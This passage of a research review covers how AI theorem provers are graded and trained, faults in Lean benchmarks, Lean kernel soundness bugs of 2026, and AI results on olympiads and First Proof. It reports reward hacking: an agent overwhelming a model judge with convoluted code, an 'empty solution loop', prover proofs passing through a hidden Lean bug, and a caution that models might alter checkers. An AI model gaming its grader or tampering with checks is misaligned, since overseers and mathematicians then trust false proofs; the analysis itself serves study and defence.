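Requiring unanimity removes two-thirds of the false acceptances, but it also rejects many more correct proofs. The judges clearly make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent and every wrong proof were equally hard to detect, a 6% false acceptance rate for the majority would mean about one wrong proof accepted unanimously, but there were seven. On a harder set where only 1% of attempts were correct, only 22% of unanimously accepted proofs would be correct at the same error rates.

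Subtle errors are harder to catch. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with each error designed to lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts scored the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 by quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and it penalizes large differences most. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

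The experts gave exactly the same score only 58% of the time, although 85% of their scores were within a point. On research-level problems, *IMProofBench* (2025) found that pairs of human graders gave the same score on a scale from 0 to 3 in 56.2% of cases, and agreed on whether a solution contained incorrect logic in only 66.7%. Some of a learned grader's apparent errors may therefore be errors or differences of taste among the experts, and a grader trained on one person's labels will copy that person's oversights.

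Results beyond olympiads are less reassuring. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that standard methods of judging university mathematics with models correlate poorly with expert judgment. *GTBench* (2026) found mostly moderate agreement between experts and a model judge on graph theory, and suggests that the judge has trouble with subtle errors about definitions in long proofs. This weakness could matter a great deal for research papers, which introduce many definitions of their own.

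### What happens when a model trains against its grader

All these rates were measured on proofs that had not been optimized to score well with the grader. The clearest measurements of training's effect come from outside mathematics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgments, and the strong grader on 92%.

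With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. With the strong grader, the model was still improving at the end of training, but the panel still rejected some of the points that the strong grader had begun to credit. This resembles the invented example in the theory section, where the score keeps rising after the work has stopped improving, although the panel is also made up of models and can be wrong.

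*Gaia2* (2026), a paper about agents that use software tools, reports a cruder failure. In one experiment, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the model judge and made it accept wrong results. The developers stopped this by adding a style check. Such a check works when the trick looks strange, but a wrong proof that reads like a good one would be much harder to screen out.

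DeepSeek repeatedly retrains the grader on the prover's newest proofs. This should help the grader stay accurate, but the published contest results don't show how its error rate changed during training. To measure that, experts would have to mark samples of accepted proofs from several points in training, without knowing which came later.

### Earlier methods: grading steps and playing games

An older approach scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a grader, called a process reward model, on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They released the labels as a dataset named PRM800K.

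Step labels are expensive, so other researchers generated them automatically. Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, has a model continue a solution from a given step several times and counts the step as good if the continuations often reach the right final answer. This doesn't work for problems without a final answer.

Checking a proof in Lean also produces the labels, which is how Kim and Yun could reward individual tactics. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label steps of written proofs. A proof counts as correct in its training data only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. The review is needed because a model may silently fix a bad proof while formalizing it, as the cubic exercise showed.

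Other recent graders also inspect proofs step by step, but they do so to judge finished proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) breaks a proof into structured pieces to expose gaps. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another checks whether they are real, much like DeepSeek's grader and meta-verifier.

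Prover–verifier games address a different problem, that of graders accepting persuasive but wrong solutions. A verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones while a prover learns to convince it. In a version that OpenAI published in 2024, the prover sometimes plays a "sneaky" role and earns its reward by making a wrong solution look right, so the verifier trains on the persuasive errors it would otherwise miss. That experiment used school-level problems with known answers, so the trainer always knew which solutions were wrong, but a new proof has no answer key to check against.

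Ospanov and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a correct solution. Their program, TROJAN, has a model insert errors into the solution, then criticize and revise it until it matches a target score. Training a grader on these proofs improved its agreement with experts.

*V₁* (2026), which trains one model to write code and judge it, warns of an "empty solution loop". The model may start writing empty or trivially wrong programs because it can judge them correctly and collect the judging reward. DeepSeek's weights of 0.76 and 0.24 discourage this behavior as long as the prover has a reasonable chance of writing a good proof.

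### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

Both companies reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO with written proofs, but the training behind such systems remains largely undisclosed, as Qu and colleagues complain.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google trained its model with new reinforcement-learning techniques that could learn from more data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. Google also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and general hints about IMO problems. Luong and Lockhart don't say how much data Google used or what scored the proofs during training. IMO officials confirmed the answers but did not examine the model or the process.

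More is public about Aletheia, the research agent that Feng, Luong and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. It runs on a version of Deep Think. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how it passes each proof between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to InfoQ (2026), it also uses Google Search to check the literature, which makes invented citations less likely. These descriptions cover how Aletheia uses a model that Google has already trained, so they don't establish whether a similar verifier supplied the reward during training.

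OpenAI has said even less. For *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Scientific American asked how the company had trained its IMO model, and Alex Wei replied with a general definition of reinforcement learning. His colleague Sheryl Hsu listed the ability to grade "outputs that aren't single answers" among the things that made the result possible. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the approach as general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal verification tools. The Decoder (2025) reported that another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work".

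These remarks suggest that OpenAI used some kind of grader for written work. They don't show whether the grader was a model, people or both, how often it was wrong, or whether Lean was used in training.

In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), researcher James Lee wrote that the company was training a new model to focus primarily on rigor, so that it could think for many hours and stay confident in its conclusions. Confidence is a poor target by itself, as an example on the same page shows. OpenAI at first believed that one of the model's proofs was likely correct, but decided it was wrong after outside experts commented.

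### Training in Lean or in prose

The strongest argument for training in Lean is that the reward stays accurate as the prover gets better. A learned grader has to improve too, because the prover's mistakes become subtler. Its training labels come either from experts, who miss more of these mistakes, or from the grader itself. A sound kernel doesn't have this problem, so developers can train for longer and search through far more attempts, and any theorem the prover proves already has a formal proof.

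One reason to train on written proofs is that every area of mathematics has written problems. Developers can also check the finished proofs in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results for which an early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments. People then used the model to prepare manuscripts, and the model formalized each argument in Lean. This check keeps proofs that a grader wrongly accepted from reaching readers, provided that the formal statements match the written ones.

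A final Lean check can't undo the effects of bad training, however. If a flawed grader has taught a model to write incorrect proofs that look convincing, Lean will reject them, but the model will also produce fewer proofs worth formalizing. A system trained on written proofs therefore still needs a good grader, even if nobody relies on the grader's verdict at the end.

Olympiad medals are poor evidence for choosing between Lean and prose. *Visored* (2026) contrasts AlphaProof's silver in 2024, won in Lean, with Deep Think's gold in 2025, won in prose, and gives this as part of the reason for keeping its own prover close to natural language. But the two systems faced different problems, with different base models and very different amounts of time. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which works in Lean, matched Deep Think on the 2025 problems by solving five of the six. They attribute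 much of the recent progress in formal proving to better informal reasoning.

Two studies come closer to a controlled comparison. *The Open Proof Corpus* examines the gap between written and formal proof generation, but it evaluates existing models, which differ in much more than how they were trained. *LeanPRM* trains copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model for the same number of updates, on either labels grounded in Lean or PRM800K's human labels. This design is much fairer, although the two datasets contain different problems and the model being trained is a grader, not a prover.

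A fair test of the two routes would train two copies of one base model on the same problems, stated in prose for one copy and in carefully checked Lean for the other. Both copies would need the same total budget, including grading, expert labels and translation. Researchers could then give both copies new theorems with trusted formal statements, let the prose-trained copy formalize its proofs within the same limit, and count how many proofs from each copy the Lean kernel accepts. They should also repeat the test in an area that Mathlib covers poorly, where the prose route should have its greatest advantage.

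## Faulty statements, test loopholes and bugs in Lean

Lean gives an accurate reward only if the formal statements are faithful, the kernel has checked every accepted proof, and the kernel is sound. Each condition has failed in practice. Faulty statements are the most common problem. Kernel bugs are rare, but they drew wide attention in the summer of 2026.

### An audit of five sets of test problems

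Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited miniF2F, ProofNet and three newer sets: FormalMath (5,560 problems), ProverBench (325 problems, published by DeepSeek) and CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems). They wrote programs that search Lean statements for typical mistakes and ran them on 13 released versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs reported 4,833 findings, most of them only warnings. For example, a program flags a division if it can't prove that the divisor is nonzero, but the divisor may be nonzero for a reason the program doesn't check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

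For 398 of the findings (399 in one passage of the paper), the programs certified the defect by finding a counterexample, a contradiction between the assumptions, or an axiom that someone had added. Half of these findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. An added axiom isn't necessarily false, and the one printed as an example in the paper is a true inequality (if *a* > −1, then −*a*/(1 + *a*) > −1). Two of the seven released versions of miniF2F contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test problems, so each of their 74 findings counts twice.

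FormalMath has 141 certified defects, about one for every 40 problems. The true number of faulty statements is probably higher, because the programs that check for defects can't check whether a statement means the same as the original problem.

The Lean version of one CombiBench problem lacked an assumption. The problem, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, is to show that if we color the midpoint of every two of 997 points in a plane red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version didn't say that the 997 points are distinct. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false. The corrected version requires distinct points. It also no longer counts each point as the midpoint between itself and itself. Counting those midpoints would have made the intended problem slightly easier.

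Another CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions. It is about an infinite word, made of the letters *a* and *b*, that repeats with smallest period *N*. To make *N* the smallest period, the Lean version required that no natural number below *N* be a period. But 0 is a natural number below *N*, and shifting a word by 0 places doesn't change it, so 0 counts as a period in Lean. No word satisfies the assumptions, so any conclusion can be proved from them. The paper prints a short model-written proof that derives the contradiction and ignores the actual question. CombiBench's developers have since corrected this statement too.

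Many other warnings concern Lean's arithmetic, such as subtraction of natural numbers, where 2 − 3 = 0. In one problem, *P* = *t*² − 12*t* + 180 for days *t* = 1 to 6, and the task is to find when *P* is 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so *t*² − 12*t* is 0 on all six days, because *t*² is smaller than 12*t*. *P* is therefore always 180, and the statement that it equals 160 exactly when *t* = 2 is false.

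Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them into Lean. ProverBench gives the general solution of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The left side should be *u* + *x*√3. For example, *x* = 1, *y* = 4 is a solution with *u* = 2. Then *u* + *x*√3 is 2 + √3, the case *n* = 1, but *x* + *u*√3 is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

Even specialists looking for faulty statements can misjudge one, as the audit itself appears to do in its first example of a missing assumption. The example is a textbook exercise on linear maps, whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the result needs this condition. However, the result follows from the fact that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, which is true in any dimension if we accept the axiom of choice, as Lean's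 standard mathematics does. The Lean statement is therefore true, though more general than the exercise.

Models do not yet audit statements reliably either. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. It did worst at detecting formulas that encode something different from the original. A developer could use such a model to choose which statements people should read first, but using it to filter training problems automatically would discard many good ones.

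### What corrected statements do to scores

A faulty statement can lower or raise a prover's score. To measure how much such faults lower scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects. The original statements were impossible to prove, so both provers they tested solved none. After the corrections, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved two.

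The effect on a whole test set is probably small. Suppose that all 141 certified defects in FormalMath made their problems impossible, and that a prover could solve 15% of the corrected versions, as DeepSeek's did here. Correcting them would raise its score by about 0.4 percentage points. Correcting statements that are too easy lowers scores. Provers scored lower on ProofNet#, a version of ProofNet with human corrections, than on the original. A typical weakened problem asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but its Lean version omits the second part.

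Comparisons between papers are even harder because each test has many versions. At least five versions of miniF2F, with different corrections, are in wide use, and researchers often don't say which one they used. So when a prover beats a score from another paper by a few problems, the lead may come from a difference between versions. A lead is much better evidence of a stronger prover if the same researchers ran both provers on the same statements.

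### Loopholes in the test setup

Even when a statement is faithful, a prover can get credit without proving it. Test files usually state each theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. If the test file is still loaded during the test, a prover can "prove" the theorem by citing it. A prover can also cite an axiom in the problem file or one of its imports, if the axiom states the result or something close to it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend stating theorems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which prevents anything from citing them, and checking the axioms behind every accepted proof.

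The tactic `native_decide` is another loophole. It proves a statement by compiling a program that tests whether the statement is true and running it outside the kernel. Lean records the result as an axiom. The proof therefore relies on Lean's compiler, which is far larger than the kernel and has had bugs that allowed proofs of `False`.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in Lean that the security company Trail of Bits found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested position was extremely far beyond the end, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

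The editor showed check marks next to this "proof", but the command `#print axioms` listed an axiom created by `native_decide` in addition to the three standard ones. A test that allows only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof. The kernel had worked correctly. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

### The proofs that DeepSeek's prover didn't finish

A bug in Lean before version 4.20.0 was more serious for AI provers because it left no suspicious axiom to find. It involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fact that proves the current goal. If the search failed, `apply?` could fill the gap with a hidden `sorry`, which Lean would normally warn about. But if the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean reported neither the error nor the `sorry`, and the file seemed to pass even though Lean had stopped before sending the theorem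 to the kernel.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of a miniF2F problem and two of PutnamBench problems. One of the Putnam problems concerns an *n* × *n* grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that if some *a* rows and *b* columns meet only in 1s, then *ab* ≤ *n*. The model's proof unpacks the assumptions, rewrites *ab* and *n* in terms of Mathlib's cardinal numbers (which also measure infinite sets), and then calls `apply?` to prove the inequality. The inequality is the whole problem, so the model hadn't proved anything of substance. The unnecessary cardinal numbers caused the type error that hid the gap.

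If a training program scored such a proof by Lean's error messages, it would give the full reward, and the model would become more likely to write similar ones, which is how reward hacking starts. Three proofs aren't enough to establish that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim. We would need to know how often the pattern appeared before and after reinforcement learning, and whether it disappeared when developers trained with a corrected version of Lean.

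We can infer even less about intent from the proofs. People often use `apply?` while drafting proofs, so a model could easily have learned it from ordinary examples. The detour through cardinal numbers is stranger, but random attempts sometimes include strange steps, and training would reinforce a rewarded one even if the model had no idea why it worked. To argue that the model knew about the bug, we would want evidence from its reasoning, such as a plan to make Lean skip the check. The reward program has to reject the proof whether or not the model knew.

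### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

Testing is a poor way to find soundness bugs because, as *Lean4Lean* explains, they are rare and usually occur in situations the developers never thought of. In 2026, strong AI models began to find such situations.

The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), dated July 22, report a bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions that contained a variable with no meaning. A malicious program could use this to make the kernel accept any statement, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program can already cheat in more direct ways, so the bug gave attackers no new abilities. It didn't affect Comparator, which re-checks a proof separately.

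The next bug did affect Comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian quotes Leonardo de Moura's postmortem at length, describes a bug in how Lean's kernel checked definitions of data types. Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its elements, which may contain collections of other elements of the same type. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle such a definition. If the definition passed along an argument that wasn't used to build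 the elements, the auxiliary type omitted that argument and the kernel never checked it, so the kernel could accept an invalid expression there. Lean's ordinary front end catches such expressions, so an exploit has to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it as version 4.32.2 the same day.

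The disproof had also passed nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel ignored, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof contained an expression that exploited nanoda's bug, in the place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

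DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, use this episode to argue that machine checking merely moves the need for trust into software. They attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots", but according to the postmortem, the two bugs were unrelated. The description better fits lean4lean, which did share the kernel's bug because its code for these definitions is a port of the official code.

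The Collatz bug led to a wider search for weaknesses. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, 2026, list 12 kernel changes. These include fixes for another soundness bug that affected Comparator, in how the kernel recognizes propositions, and for several soundness bugs that didn't affect Comparator.

Version 4.34.0 followed on September 14. According to Lean's release notes, it fixes three more ways to prove `False`, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who found them with the company's internal models:

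- The kernel saved the results of comparing expressions. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. Its comparison test is incomplete and doesn't guarantee this, so the answer to one question could depend on which questions came earlier.
- When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression. This made it possible to extract data from a proof. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so extracting different data from them can lead to a contradiction.
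- Lean counts how many references each object in memory has. A proof could make this counter overflow and corrupt the memory, if the computer had at least 18 gigabytes free.

All three bugs require an input built to trigger them. Ordinary Lean code will almost never do so by accident, but anyone who accepts files from strangers or AI systems has to consider them. The table shows how two other checkers handled these bugs and the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

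| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Not affected, but an old version accepted the disproof | Affected |
| Saved comparisons | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
| Data extracted from a proof | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
| Overflowing counter | Not affected | Probably affected, since it runs on Lean's own runtime |

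Neither nanoda nor lean4lean covers all four rows alone, but together they do if nanoda is up to date and lean4lean does avoid the third bug.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn that an undetected flaw could spread through a shared library until much of formal mathematics depends on it. That could happen, but once a bug is fixed, we can find out which old proofs depended on it by running the fixed kernel on them again. Lean 4.35.0 still accepts all of Mathlib, so none of Mathlib's proofs depends on a flaw that the developers have fixed.

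### Is Lean's kernel too large?

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he objects to how much Lean puts in its kernel, the part that has to be correct. According to readers discussing the post on Hacker News, he thinks systems that store complete proofs seem to end up with large kernels because they build recursive functions and complex data types into the logic. Other systems, such as HOL Light, construct these outside the kernel from simpler rules, which keeps the kernel small.

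Some readers defended Lean's design because stored proofs have to stay reasonably small, which is easier if the kernel can evaluate functions than if the proof must record every step of a calculation. They also noted that Lean is a programming language, and many of its users want to run the programs they reason about. Another reader replied that Isabelle can also turn definitions into programs, without storing proofs, and that building these features into the kernel is an outdated choice now that AI has made formalization fast.

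The release notes partly support Paulson. The Collatz bug was in the kernel's code for data types that contain collections of themselves, and at least four of the 12 kernel changes in version 4.33.0 concern the same family of definitions. In a HOL-style system, a mistake in that code would normally cause an error instead of a false theorem, because the small kernel would still check each step. The overflowing counter, however, was in the software the kernel runs on, so a smaller kernel running on the same software could have had the same problem.

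Replacing Lean's logic now would be a huge undertaking because so much mathematics is already written in it. After the Collatz bug, Lean FRO chose to strengthen the checking around the existing design. In the notes for version 4.32.2, it promised more hardening, testing and independent checkers.

### What each defense catches

In a May 2025 post on the Lean forum, Rute called for a checker that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs and on submissions for prize money. He wanted the developers to treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug. SafeVerify, an existing tool, does part of this. According to its description on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, it compares a submission with a file containing the intended statements, rechecks the submission with the kernel, and allows only the three standard axioms.

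Comparator adds isolation and the option of a second kernel. It catches changed statements, added axioms, `sorry` and `native_decide`, as well as programs that tamper with the running kernel. It should also catch the `apply?` bug, because the theorem never reached the kernel and Comparator should find no proof of it in the exported file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, write that Comparator doesn't address this bug.

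Comparator can't catch an error in the kernel it uses or an unfaithful statement in the trusted file. A second kernel helps catch kernel errors. Lean (2026) argued in a June presentation that disagreement between kernels reveals bugs neither would catch alone. The developers and other volunteers now compare many kernels on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests. Joachim Breitner counted five checkers there in February 2026, and programmers have since added many more, including some in Java, Fortran and COBOL.

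Lean Kernel Arena measures a checker's completeness, the share of valid proofs it accepts, and its soundness, the share of invalid proofs it rejects (*Checker "sonanoda"*). Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepts all 97 valid tests and rejects all 150 invalid ones (*Checker "official"*). Nanoda accepts the same 97 and rejects 148 of the invalid tests, with no verdict on the other two (*Checker "nanoda"*).

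A perfect score covers only mistakes that somebody has already turned into a test. The number of checkers is also a poor guide to safety. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* lists one, canonical-min, that correctly rejects only 42 of the 150 invalid tests. Other checkers share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation", because its author derived it from the official kernel.

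Checking a proof with a second kernel doesn't take long. On the machine used for Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel checked all of Mathlib in 34 minutes, nanoda in 16 and lean4lean in 40. One new proof is far smaller than Mathlib, so a developer could run a second kernel on every proof that earns a reward, provided the kernel doesn't recheck the library each time. There is little reason to rely on only one kernel for a claimed result as important as the Riemann Hypothesis.

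Checking a proof with two kernels protects much better against accidents than against a determined search for bugs. Someone trying to fool both kernels only needs one bug in each and a way to exploit both bugs in one proof, as in the Collatz disproof. Adding a third kernel and keeping every checker up to date make this harder. A model trained against a fixed set of kernels could eventually find such a combination, so developers should save accepted proofs and check them again whenever a kernel changes. They should also prevent the model from altering the checkers, since altering them may be easier than finding a bug in each one.

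A proof that a checker is correct would give much stronger protection. *Lean4Lean* works towards this by stating the rules of Lean's logic and verifying, in Lean, a checker that follows them. Once complete, such a proof would rule out classes of mistakes, such as skipping an argument or giving the wrong answer about a proposition, without anyone having to think of a test for them. It would still depend on the rules being right and on the compiler and runtime doing what the checker's code specifies. The overflowing counter, for example, could defeat a checker whose code was logically correct. Running a verified checker alongside one built on a different runtime would guard against that failure.

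## How often AI proofs hold up in contests, First Proof and open problems

A success rate for AI proofs means little unless we know how many problems the system tried, how many attempts it had at each, and who marked the results. Contests are a good place to start because they fix the problems in advance.

### Olympiads and the Putnam

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which had six problems worth 7 points each, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported scoring 35 of 42 points. The olympiad's own markers graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's work, so its score is unofficial, but it published the proofs for anyone to check. According to a summary on the Lean community's forum, OpenAI's model used no tools, internet access or Lean and had about as much time as the students, but the amount of computation was unclear. Neither company said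 how many candidate solutions its system produced for each one it submitted.

Public models did far worse on the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, averaged 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal, according to MathArena, a project that has experts mark models' proofs. The models scored this low even though each one wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose the best one itself.

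The startup Axiom reported that its AxiomProver proved all 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam exam in Lean, eight of them within the exam's time limit. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, which leaves little room for generous grading as long as the formal statements match the problems.

Contest problems have short solutions that somebody already knows. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of much harder problems from the research institute Epoch AI, scores final answers, not proofs, so its scores don't measure how often a model's proofs are right.

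### First Proof's first round

First Proof, a project started by eleven mathematicians, tests AI on questions that came up in research. In February 2026 the organizers published ten questions. They had already answered each with a proof of at most five pages but had never made the proofs public, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Anyone could enter, and the organizers released their proofs about a week later.

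They also tested public models themselves. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. After the company consulted experts, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he thought the model's answers to six problems (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Within a week OpenAI conceded that the answer to problem 2 was wrong.

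The other five also don't amount to an unaided success rate of five in ten. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. The model also changed during the week, solving two of the problems at the start and at least three more as training continued. First Proof's rules allowed no human mathematical input, and it is hard to say which of these steps broke the rules.

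Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia did about as well. Its developers reported that it solved six problems correctly, including problem 2, based on the majority verdict of the experts they consulted. The experts disagreed about one of the six.

The organizers didn't grade any entries. Mathematicians argued about them on a forum. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some entries were nearly impossible to check and that it could be hard to tell how much humans had contributed. For the second round, the organizers therefore ran every system themselves and turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models.

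### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round, which had ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Each system had one attempt at each problem, 24 hours in total and no human help.

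Thirty experts graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. There would have been 40, but a technical fault lost one of the ten from ProofCouncil, a harness project led from ETH Zürich. At least two referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Referees treated a gap as minor if they were so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct and comprehensible solution passed no matter how bad its writing or citations were.

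For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which is about maps between four-dimensional boxes.

A system could pass without answering the whole question. In Problem 3, nonnegative weights add up to 1, and each is switched on independently with probability *p*. The task is to find all *p* for which, whatever the weights are, the total weight switched on is at least *p* with probability at least *p*.

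Some values of *p* are easy to rule out. If *p* is between 1/2 and 1, two equal weights give a counterexample. Both must be on for the total to reach *p*, which has probability *p*², less than *p*. If *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, three equal weights give one. At least two must be on, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, also less than *p* (at *p* = 0.4 it is 0.352). The hard part is proving the inequality for *p* up to 1/3, where it may always hold. The two mathematicians who contributed the problem could prove it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it with a famous conjecture about sums of numbers.

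ProofCouncil ruled out the same values above 1/3. It also proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. It missed the connection with the conjecture, so it didn't get the range up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but the referees passed its solution because the mathematics was correct and new. They rejected a solution by UCLA's harness that relied on a false lemma, which the solution attributed to papers that don't seem to contain it.

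Three systems passed problem 2 by adapting a published proof. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had recently proved a theorem about paper Möbius bands and changed the setting so that nobody could apply the theorem directly. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. The three systems translated his argument into the new setting, and two of them copied his labels without citing his paper. Adapting known arguments is a useful skill and makes up much of research, but it is weaker evidence of originality than one might infer from the score. One system showed more originality on problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, by solving it in a way that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

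The failed solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail but the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. A learned grader that misses such gaps would reward this style, though the referee reports don't show whether training caused it.

The score of seven out of ten isn't a success rate for research questions in general. Before choosing the ten problems, the organizers tested several public models on them with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none. This selection made the test harder than a random sample of similar questions. On the other hand, every problem had a proof of at most eight pages, and an open problem may not have one that short.

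### Higher scores in October

The third round tested five systems on ten more problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra on its own, a new version of ProofCouncil, two harnesses that hadn't taken part in June, and Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5. The organizers again allowed one attempt per problem and introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when they didn't have a good one. This makes sense because referees have to spend time checking wrong proofs.

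First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June:

| System | Solved in June | Cost in June | Solved in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | about $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

(The June scores follow from the October ones. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system in June at "six or seven", which shows how much depends on what counts as solved.)

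ProofCouncil, which uses Astra along with other models, solved two more problems in October than Astra did with a single query per problem, and cost about $1,850 more in total. The open-weight entry, a harness built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, cost about $2,000, but all of its solutions contained major errors, which suggests that spending more on computation can't always make up for a weaker model.

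We shouldn't read much into the exact scores. If we treat the ten problems as a random sample, 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. The problems also changed between rounds, so part of the improvement may be luck. But both scores rose while costs fell, which makes real progress more likely.

At least one system correctly solved each problem in October. Their combined result still isn't ten out of ten, because without referees, a reader would have had to work out which solutions to trust. Writing and citation were also still weak. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

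### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

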